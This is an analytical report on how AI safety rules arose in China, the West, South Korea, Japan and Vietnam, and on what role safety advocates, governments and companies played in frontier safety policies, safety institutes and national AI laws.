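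CnAISDA doesn't test models, which is the main work of its British counterpart. Some of its members do, but they did so before it existed. It has no power over Chinese companies, and in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official from the state planning commission has confirmed that the government backs it. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main function is to represent China abroad, and they think the government's motive was mostly to have a seat in international talks.

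CnAISDA's founders kept catastrophic risk in its brief at a time when others were dropping it. France and India had announced their institutes a few weeks earlier without discussing the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". China didn't need that sentence to take part in international discussions about AI, so it probably reflects what Yao and the other founders believe.

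The case that British officials were necessary for CnAISDA is stronger than the case for any campaigner. They made catastrophic risk the subject of the 2023 summit and invited China despite considerable criticism at home. CnAISDA also presents itself as the Chinese version of the kind of institute they created. Without the British institute, Yao and Xue would still have worried about AI, but they would have had no existing institute for which to propose a Chinese counterpart.

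### The Western counterparts

In the West, the people behind each of these measures are much better documented, and they include safety advocates nearly every time.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which later became the separate nonprofit METR. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies set capability thresholds and name the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, which covered more types of risk and refined how the company assesses them. Companies wrote these policies and can rewrite them. The companies were necessary because, for example, only OpenAI could promise how it would treat its own models, but the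 idea of tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities came largely from people in or close to the safety community.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government built Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, out of a taskforce it had set up earlier in 2023. It hired researchers from AI companies and safety organisations, and Yoshua Bengio advised the taskforce. The institute tests, among other things, whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It depends on companies to give it access because no British law requires them to.

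The EU has gone further. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, and Bengio chaired one of the groups that worked on the safety chapter. Companies and civil society groups commented on the drafts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

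California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety policy and to report serious incidents to the state. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047. Wiener drew on a report from experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. The sponsors included Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which both campaign on AI safety, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

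| Measure | Force | Documented behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Western companies' safety policies | Voluntary at first | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind; METR's researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests by agreement | Sunak's government; researchers from companies and nonprofits |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting binding duties | European Commission; independent experts, including Bengio |
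| California's SB 53 | Binding | Wiener and Newsom; safety groups; Anthropic |
| China's Frameworks 1.0–3.0 | Guidance | CAC and TC260; Chinese institutes and companies |
| China's company commitments | Voluntary | Industry alliance and 17 companies |
| Shanghai risk framework | Voluntary | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Concordia AI |
| CnAISDA | No power over companies | Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, with government backing |

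SB 53 is the best evidence in the table that advocates mattered. Safety groups were peripheral to California's laws on labels and companions, but they sponsored this one. Catastrophic risk had no publicized victims, such as a teenager who had died or a film star who had been humiliated, to bring it to the legislature's attention, so someone else had to. The evidence from the EU is less clear. Officials might have regulated general-purpose models after ChatGPT anyway, but without people like Bengio the text would probably have included less about loss of control.

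### Advocates, or lagging models?

This may mean that safeguards against catastrophic risk, unlike labels, need advocates and cooperative companies. China adopted labels and chatbot tests without such advocates. It addressed catastrophic risk only after its scientists had spent time with the advocates, and even then it copied the forms of Western measures, including the Seoul commitments and the safety institute.

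The other explanation is that China adopted safeguards later because its models posed less risk. A model that can't plan a cyberattack doesn't need a safeguard against planning one, and until recently the best Chinese models were well behind the best American ones. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies debate. Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up, which would benefit Huawei because it sells the chips they would use. *AI Safety in China* reports a similar view from a major state-affiliated think tank, which has less of a commercial stake. The think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

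The dates don't fit the second reading very well. The Third Plenum's call for oversight, Framework 1.0 and the companies' commitments all came in the second half of 2024, before DeepSeek's R1 convinced many observers in January 2025 that Chinese models were competitive. If lagging models had been the main obstacle, these measures should have come afterwards. Chinese models have since narrowed the gap to months, but the measures are still voluntary.

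China's priority on growth better explains why its measures lack force. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in both words and actions. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the CAC was in no hurry to write more binding rules after those on generative AI, and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. SCSP observes that companies also find it hard to prioritise a distant danger when letting through forbidden political content can lose them their business. Wanting growth doesn't set China apart, though, since the US government wants it too and also has no binding federal test for catastrophic risks.

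These measures also have domestic origins. The party leadership produced the Third Plenum's decision, and the official explainer for it mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations rather than weapons. In *People's Daily*, however, an official in Jiangsu province interpreted the same passage of the decision as a call for research on frontier safety and controllable large models. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI. TC260 repeats that list almost word for word in Framework 3.0. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time, and Concordia AI listed his appearance among the event's main AI safety news. In Washington that September, he said that AI must stay under human control.

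AI agents are the best example of that route. China issued a policy on them in May 2026, four months before TC260 gave them their own category. The State Council wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government with that target has strong reason to care whether an agent misuses a password or deletes the wrong files, even without warnings from foreign scientists.

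"Human control" can also have a purely domestic meaning. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security and the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest, and the first remedy he proposed was stronger party leadership. In the same month the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down AI as "fearmongering". SCSP asks whose control Xi has in mind. It was set up to help the United States compete with China, so it has a reason to stress this difference in meaning, but Chen's essay supports the point.

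The domestic route is partly connected to the foreign one. Singer and colleagues think that a speech by Xi shows possible influence from the group behind CnAISDA, which has close ties to Western scientists. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed the change in official thinking largely to the technology itself, and partly to groups inside China that raised the issue and got the leadership to listen. He added that the government had opened AI safety for discussion but had not yet settled its position. The technology behind the change was mostly Western, as were many of the experiments that revealed its dangers.

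TC260 has written most about agents and cyberattacks, where the ministries have their own reasons to act. Western advocates care most about thresholds for stopping development, which appear in the Shanghai laboratory's framework. CnAISDA asks for early-warning thresholds in its founding document. People in regular contact with the advocates wrote both documents. Without that contact, China would probably still have guidance on agents by 2026, with something about human control in the preface, but it is hard to see who would have written the thresholds for stopping development.

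The CAC decides whether the red lines ever become binding. It could have TC260 add tasks on weapons or self-copying to the chatbot test without waiting for a new law. Even that wouldn't show which explanation is right, because Chinese models have been catching up in the same years that Chinese scientists have been talking to the advocates.

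## Safeguards in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam

China is a one-party state whose internet regulator, the CAC, can write binding rules without parliamentary approval, so an ambitious official there can introduce rules that might require a campaign in a democracy. The main objection to generalising from China is that its rules may show only that authoritarian governments don't need advocates.

South Korea, Japan and Vietnam allow a rough test of the objection. If it is right, a democracy should have few binding safeguards unless outside groups pressed for them, while another one-party state should be able to adopt them without such groups. South Korea and Japan are democracies, and the Communist Party governs Vietnam alone. All three countries passed general AI laws between December 2024 and December 2025.

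### How South Korea got its law

South Korea's government first planned an AI law in December 2019. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes most of what followed to the Ministry of Science and ICT and Korean civic groups. The ministry had one of its agencies write a draft, and legislators then introduced eleven bills.

The part of the ministry that handles AI grew out of a telecoms regulator, which began as a postal agency and had already expanded into regulating internet platforms. Park thinks the ministry chose a single law for every industry, modelled on the EU AI Act, partly to win authority that other ministries also wanted. The CAC had done much the same when it established itself as the regulator for recommendation algorithms.

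Park, a law professor, advised the ministry against copying the EU in 2021 and belongs to a presidential AI council that wants the law amended. Having taken a side is a reason to give less weight to Park's claims about bureaucratic ambition, but not to Park's account of the legislative history.

South Korean civic groups stopped one version of the country's AI law. In February 2023 a parliamentary subcommittee approved a combined bill based on the principle of "allow first, regulate later". Human rights and privacy groups objected, and in August the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2024. The next National Assembly dropped the principle, combined nineteen new bills and passed the result on December 26, 2024. The chair of the legislation committee had argued for passing the bill first and fixing any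 unfinished parts later.

Ministry officials have hinted that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the industry, and that they accepted duties for companies to win support from civic groups and progressive legislators. This is good evidence that the groups were needed for the duties South Korea adopted in 2024. The officials' account partly conflicts with Park's other claim, since a ministry that wanted more authority would presumably have wanted some duties to enforce. The groups probably made the law stricter than the ministry would have chosen, but they didn't get the list of banned practices they had asked for. When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups described the regulation as "virtually non-existent", according to Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*.

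Companies wanted fewer requirements. Naver, which has about 63% of the Korean search market, and the messaging company Kakao liked the support for industry but disliked the duties. A trade association representing Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business asked the government not to require outside certification. Officials listened carefully, partly because they worried about trade relations with the United States.

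Park's list of key players includes no Western safety advocates. The Korean groups have foreign allies, but APC (2025), the international network that published one group's account of the dispute, works on digital rights. For most of the act, then, South Korea supports the objection only in part, because the campaigners a democracy may have needed were local and had other concerns.

### What the Korean act requires

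South Korea's AI framework act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its broadest duties concern "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields. These fields include drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

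A company has to check in advance whether its system counts, and can ask the ministry to decide. If it does, the company must plan for risks, protect users and have people oversee the system. It must also explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible, and keep records of all this. It only has to "endeavor" to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights.

The ministry then narrowed these duties through its decree and guidelines. For example, hiring software is high-impact if it makes the decision by itself, but generally not if it helps a manager choose between applicants. In January 2026 the ministry said few existing systems other than highly autonomous cars qualified.

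The guidelines also changed whom the law protects. Suppose one company develops an automated hiring system, another resells it and an employer uses it to reject an applicant. The EU AI Act gives the developer and the employer duties that protect the applicant, while the Korean guidelines give the developer and the reseller duties that mainly protect the employer, because the employer is the "user". Park blames careless drafting and the ministry's background in telecoms, where protecting customers from the phone company makes sense. The presidential council has told the ministry to prepare an amendment that would protect the people affected.

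Article 32 applies to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could have broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites American practice, including California's law on frontier models, to justify the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would meet the EU's threshold but not Korea's.

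No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote, and only a few American ones were thought to have, so for now the duty applies to foreign companies. Those with large enough sales or enough Korean users must name a local representative whom the ministry can contact.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. As with China's 2021 rules, the greater threat is the power to order a company to suspend its service. The ministry is also limiting enforcement for at least a year. During that time, it will generally investigate or fine anyone only in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. Officials have said they may extend the period, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

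South Korea has amended the act, mostly to promote AI. The official database lists an amendment dated two days before the act took effect, with new articles on research institutes and help with the cost of using AI (KLRI, 2026). Other parts of the amendment took effect only on July 21, including rules on public procurement and a wider definition of people at risk of being left behind by AI (Shin & Kim, 2026, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고*). In November 2026 the presidential council decided that the government should revise the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and national security, which the act doesn't cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later, critics were still complaining that companies couldn't tell who had which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

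### The clause that came from California

Article 32 is the only part of the act clearly connected to Western safety advocates. Park describes it as in line with the declarations from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the Seoul summit of May 2024, and finds that it drew partly on California's SB 1047. The subcommittee approved a version of the Korean bill in February 2023, before all three, so the clause, at least in its present form, must have been added later.

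Three months after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, South Korea's National Assembly passed a law that borrowed from the bill. SB 1047's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have let the state sue over mass harm. The relevant article of the Korean law contains neither provision.

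The Seoul summit also brought the advocates to South Korea. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended, and complained to the *Guardian* that the industry had distracted governments from existential risk. Yoshua Bengio chaired the scientific report on AI safety that governments received for the summit. The governments agreed there to cooperate through their safety institutes, and South Korea opened its own in November 2024. That institute worked on the guideline that tells companies how to comply with Article 32. (The voluntary commitments that companies signed at the summit are a separate matter, since they bind nobody under Korean law.)

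None of this shows who proposed the clause. The drafters could have taken the idea from the EU AI Act, which they were already copying and which has its own duties for the most capable models. But safety advocates had lobbied for those duties too, so Article 32 probably depended on their work at some point, even if no advocate ever spoke to a Korean legislator.

South Korea adopted the article for models it didn't have. This is evidence against the view, which some people hold about China, that countries adopt such safeguards only when their own models become dangerous. Not having such models may have made adoption easier, because Naver and Kakao had little reason to oppose a duty that would apply only to American companies.

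South Korean support for safety measures has limits. In September 2026, when American AI leaders were calling for slower development, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected the idea for South Korea, though he did want effective safeguards. He argued that slowing down while still catching up is quite different from adjusting the pace while in the lead (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). The same debate drew new attention to South Korea's AI Basic Act, according to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*.

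Korean politicians have also found their own reasons to go further. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine bills to amend the act between June 22 and August 3. One, from the conservative legislator Kim Seong-won, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. His office cited cyberattacks on infrastructure, which suggests that reports of hacking can now lead a legislator to propose a rule for powerful models. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Neither had become law when 안 reported on them.

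### Why Japan chose guidance

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), dates the law to June 4, and the last parts took effect that September. Companies must cooperate with the government's measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance. The act contains no fines, and it provides no punishment for companies that ignore the guidance.

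The government's one-page outline, also on Japanese Law Translation, gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about AI. The first reason influenced the law's design more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* explains that ministers wanted Japan to become the world's "most AI-friendly country" and avoided strict rules because adoption and investment were low. They also expected existing laws to address many of the problems AI might cause. For example, if a Japanese company's hiring software rejects women, the law on equal employment still applies, and the AI act lets the government investigate the cause.

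The act also created a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister. Official guidance may carry more weight than its legal status suggests, since the same ministers oversee licences, subsidies and public contracts. But nobody has yet shown that guidance under the act has changed an AI company's behaviour.

In February 2024 a working group of legislators from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party sketched a stricter law for developers of the largest models. It would have required safety testing and reports to the government, with penalties for companies that failed to comply. Its duties resembled the White House commitments of July 2023. The 2025 act included none of these requirements or penalties, and the party has not returned to them as its main approach. The party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) proposes to move the discussion from "more or less regulation"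 to "designing trust".

Japan has dealt with catastrophic risk through voluntary measures. It chaired the G7 in 2023 and led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. Under the code, developers should consider whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or copy itself. The White House commitments had covered the same dangers three months earlier, so governments probably brought the advocates' concern about self-copying into the code.

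### What Japan's safety institute does

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain's summit. The institute is part of a government agency that promotes information technology, and it works with many ministries. Much of its early output was guidance, including a guide to evaluating AI systems and another to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

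The evaluation guide has ten headings, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and high-risk uses. A company with a customer-service chatbot could use most of it, but much less of it would help someone find out whether a model would resist being shut down. The institute has also compared Japanese guidance with American standards and taken part in joint tests with institutes in other countries.

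Japan's AI Safety Institute can't demand access to a model or block its release. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the cabinet's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 called for strengthening the institute so that it could carry out technical evaluations. It does more practical work than China's CnAISDA, which mainly represents Chinese institutions abroad, and has put more effort than Britain's institute into helping companies check their own products.

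Japan's institute would probably not have existed by early 2024 without the British one, which safety advocates had helped staff and advise. Some advocates also had direct contact with Japan. In April 2024 a local group, AI Safety Tokyo, helped run a technical conference where researchers from Western companies and nonprofits spoke. There is no evidence that anyone involved shaped the Promotion Act, and it contains little that they would have asked for.

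Japan is therefore a more useful case for testing whether contact with advocates is enough to produce binding rules. It had an AI safety institute, took part in every AI summit and had a small safety community in Tokyo, but it chose not to impose binding requirements on developers of powerful models.

### Vietnam's law and its European model

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on December 10, 2025, and it took effect on March 1, 2026. In July, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government portal's full translation, presented it as the law in force. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the drafting and moved fast, with a draft open for public comment in October, about two months before the vote.

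The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems could seriously harm life, health, rights, the public interest or national security. Medium-risk systems could mislead or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

A company that supplies a system must classify its risk before putting it into use, and notify the ministry if the risk is medium or high. High-risk systems must be assessed against the law's requirements, and for some of them an outside body must certify the result. The supplier also has to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Companies must tell people when they are dealing directly with AI and mark AI-generated media. Systems already running in March 2026 have a year to comply, or eighteen months if they are used in health care, education or finance.

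The October draft had a fourth class, for systems that posed an unacceptable risk, and banned them, according to Apolat Legal's *Classification of artificial intelligence systems under the Draft Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026). The final law has no such class but prohibits certain acts, such as using AI to deceive people or to exploit vulnerable groups, which shifts the focus of the bans from the product to the person misusing it.

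Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam took many of the concepts in its law from the EU AI Act. Digital Watch also finds that the law closely mirrors the European one, but with more emphasis on digital sovereignty and on building AI at home. Vietnamese officials may have looked to South Korea too. In October 2025, while the draft was still open, the legal publication Pháp luật và Phát triển ran a detailed description of the Korean act. People near the drafting could therefore have known about the Korean law, but this doesn't show that they borrowed from it.

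No Western safety advocate has a documented role in Vietnam's law, but this is only weak evidence that they had none, because nobody has traced its drafting the way Sheehan traced China's or Park traced South Korea's. The law's content is more informative. Digital Watch lists misinformation, copyright infringement and deepfakes among the risks that prompted it. The law classifies systems by what they do and whom they could harm, not by the computing power used to train them. Vietnam copied the European approach to risky uses but left out the rules on powerful models, the part the advocates had worked on.

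### Does the political system predict the difference?

| | South Korea | Japan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political system | Democracy | Democracy | One-party state |
| Duties for risky uses | Binding, with most fines on hold | Existing laws and guidance | Binding, with more time for older systems |
| Labels on AI-generated media | Required | Not required by the AI act | Required |
| Duties for the most powerful models | Binding above 10²⁶ calculations | Voluntary | No threshold based on computing power |
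| Safety institute | Opened in 2024 | Opened in 2024 | Not in the international network at its founding |
| Documented pressure | Science ministry, civic groups, legislators | Cabinet and ruling party | Science ministry |
| Main foreign influence | EU; SB 1047 for powerful models | G7 and Britain's institute | EU |

A country's political system is a poor guide to what its AI law contains. Vietnam is a one-party state like China, but its law is much more like South Korea's than like anything in China, where the CAC has written separate rules for each technology. South Korea and Japan are both democracies, and they chose nearly opposite approaches.

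The objection is more convincing as a claim about who has to push for safeguards. South Korea had organised campaigners and adopted binding duties. Japan had a worried public but no comparable campaign on record, and it adopted no binding duties. Vietnam adopted them without any known campaign. This fits the objection if "advocates" means any outside group, not only people concerned with catastrophic risk. But two democracies are too few to settle the question, and Japan's government had economic reasons to avoid strict rules regardless of campaigning. India, another democracy, required labels after pressure from film stars, courts and its own prime minister.

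The most common safeguards are duties for risky uses and labeling requirements. South Korea and Vietnam have both, and China also requires labels. But South Korea and Vietnam worked from the same European text, so they are closer to one observation than two. They are better evidence that a government can import such rules without a local safety movement than that it would have invented them without one.

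Measures on catastrophic risk follow a different pattern. South Korea, Japan and China all sent delegations to Britain's 2023 summit, and each now has some measure on catastrophic risk and a related institute or association. Vietnam did not sign the summit's declaration and has no comparable measure. Wealth could explain this difference just as well as international contact, because the three countries that went to Britain also have much larger AI industries than Vietnam. South Korea's Article 32 is some evidence that contact mattered, since no Korean company had built a model that it covered.

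Contact still didn't determine whether the measures were binding. China, under a Communist Party, and Japan, under an elected government, both kept theirs voluntary and gave priority to growth. South Korea wanted growth just as much, but it was already passing a general AI law in late 2024, and its legislators could borrow from a Californian bill.
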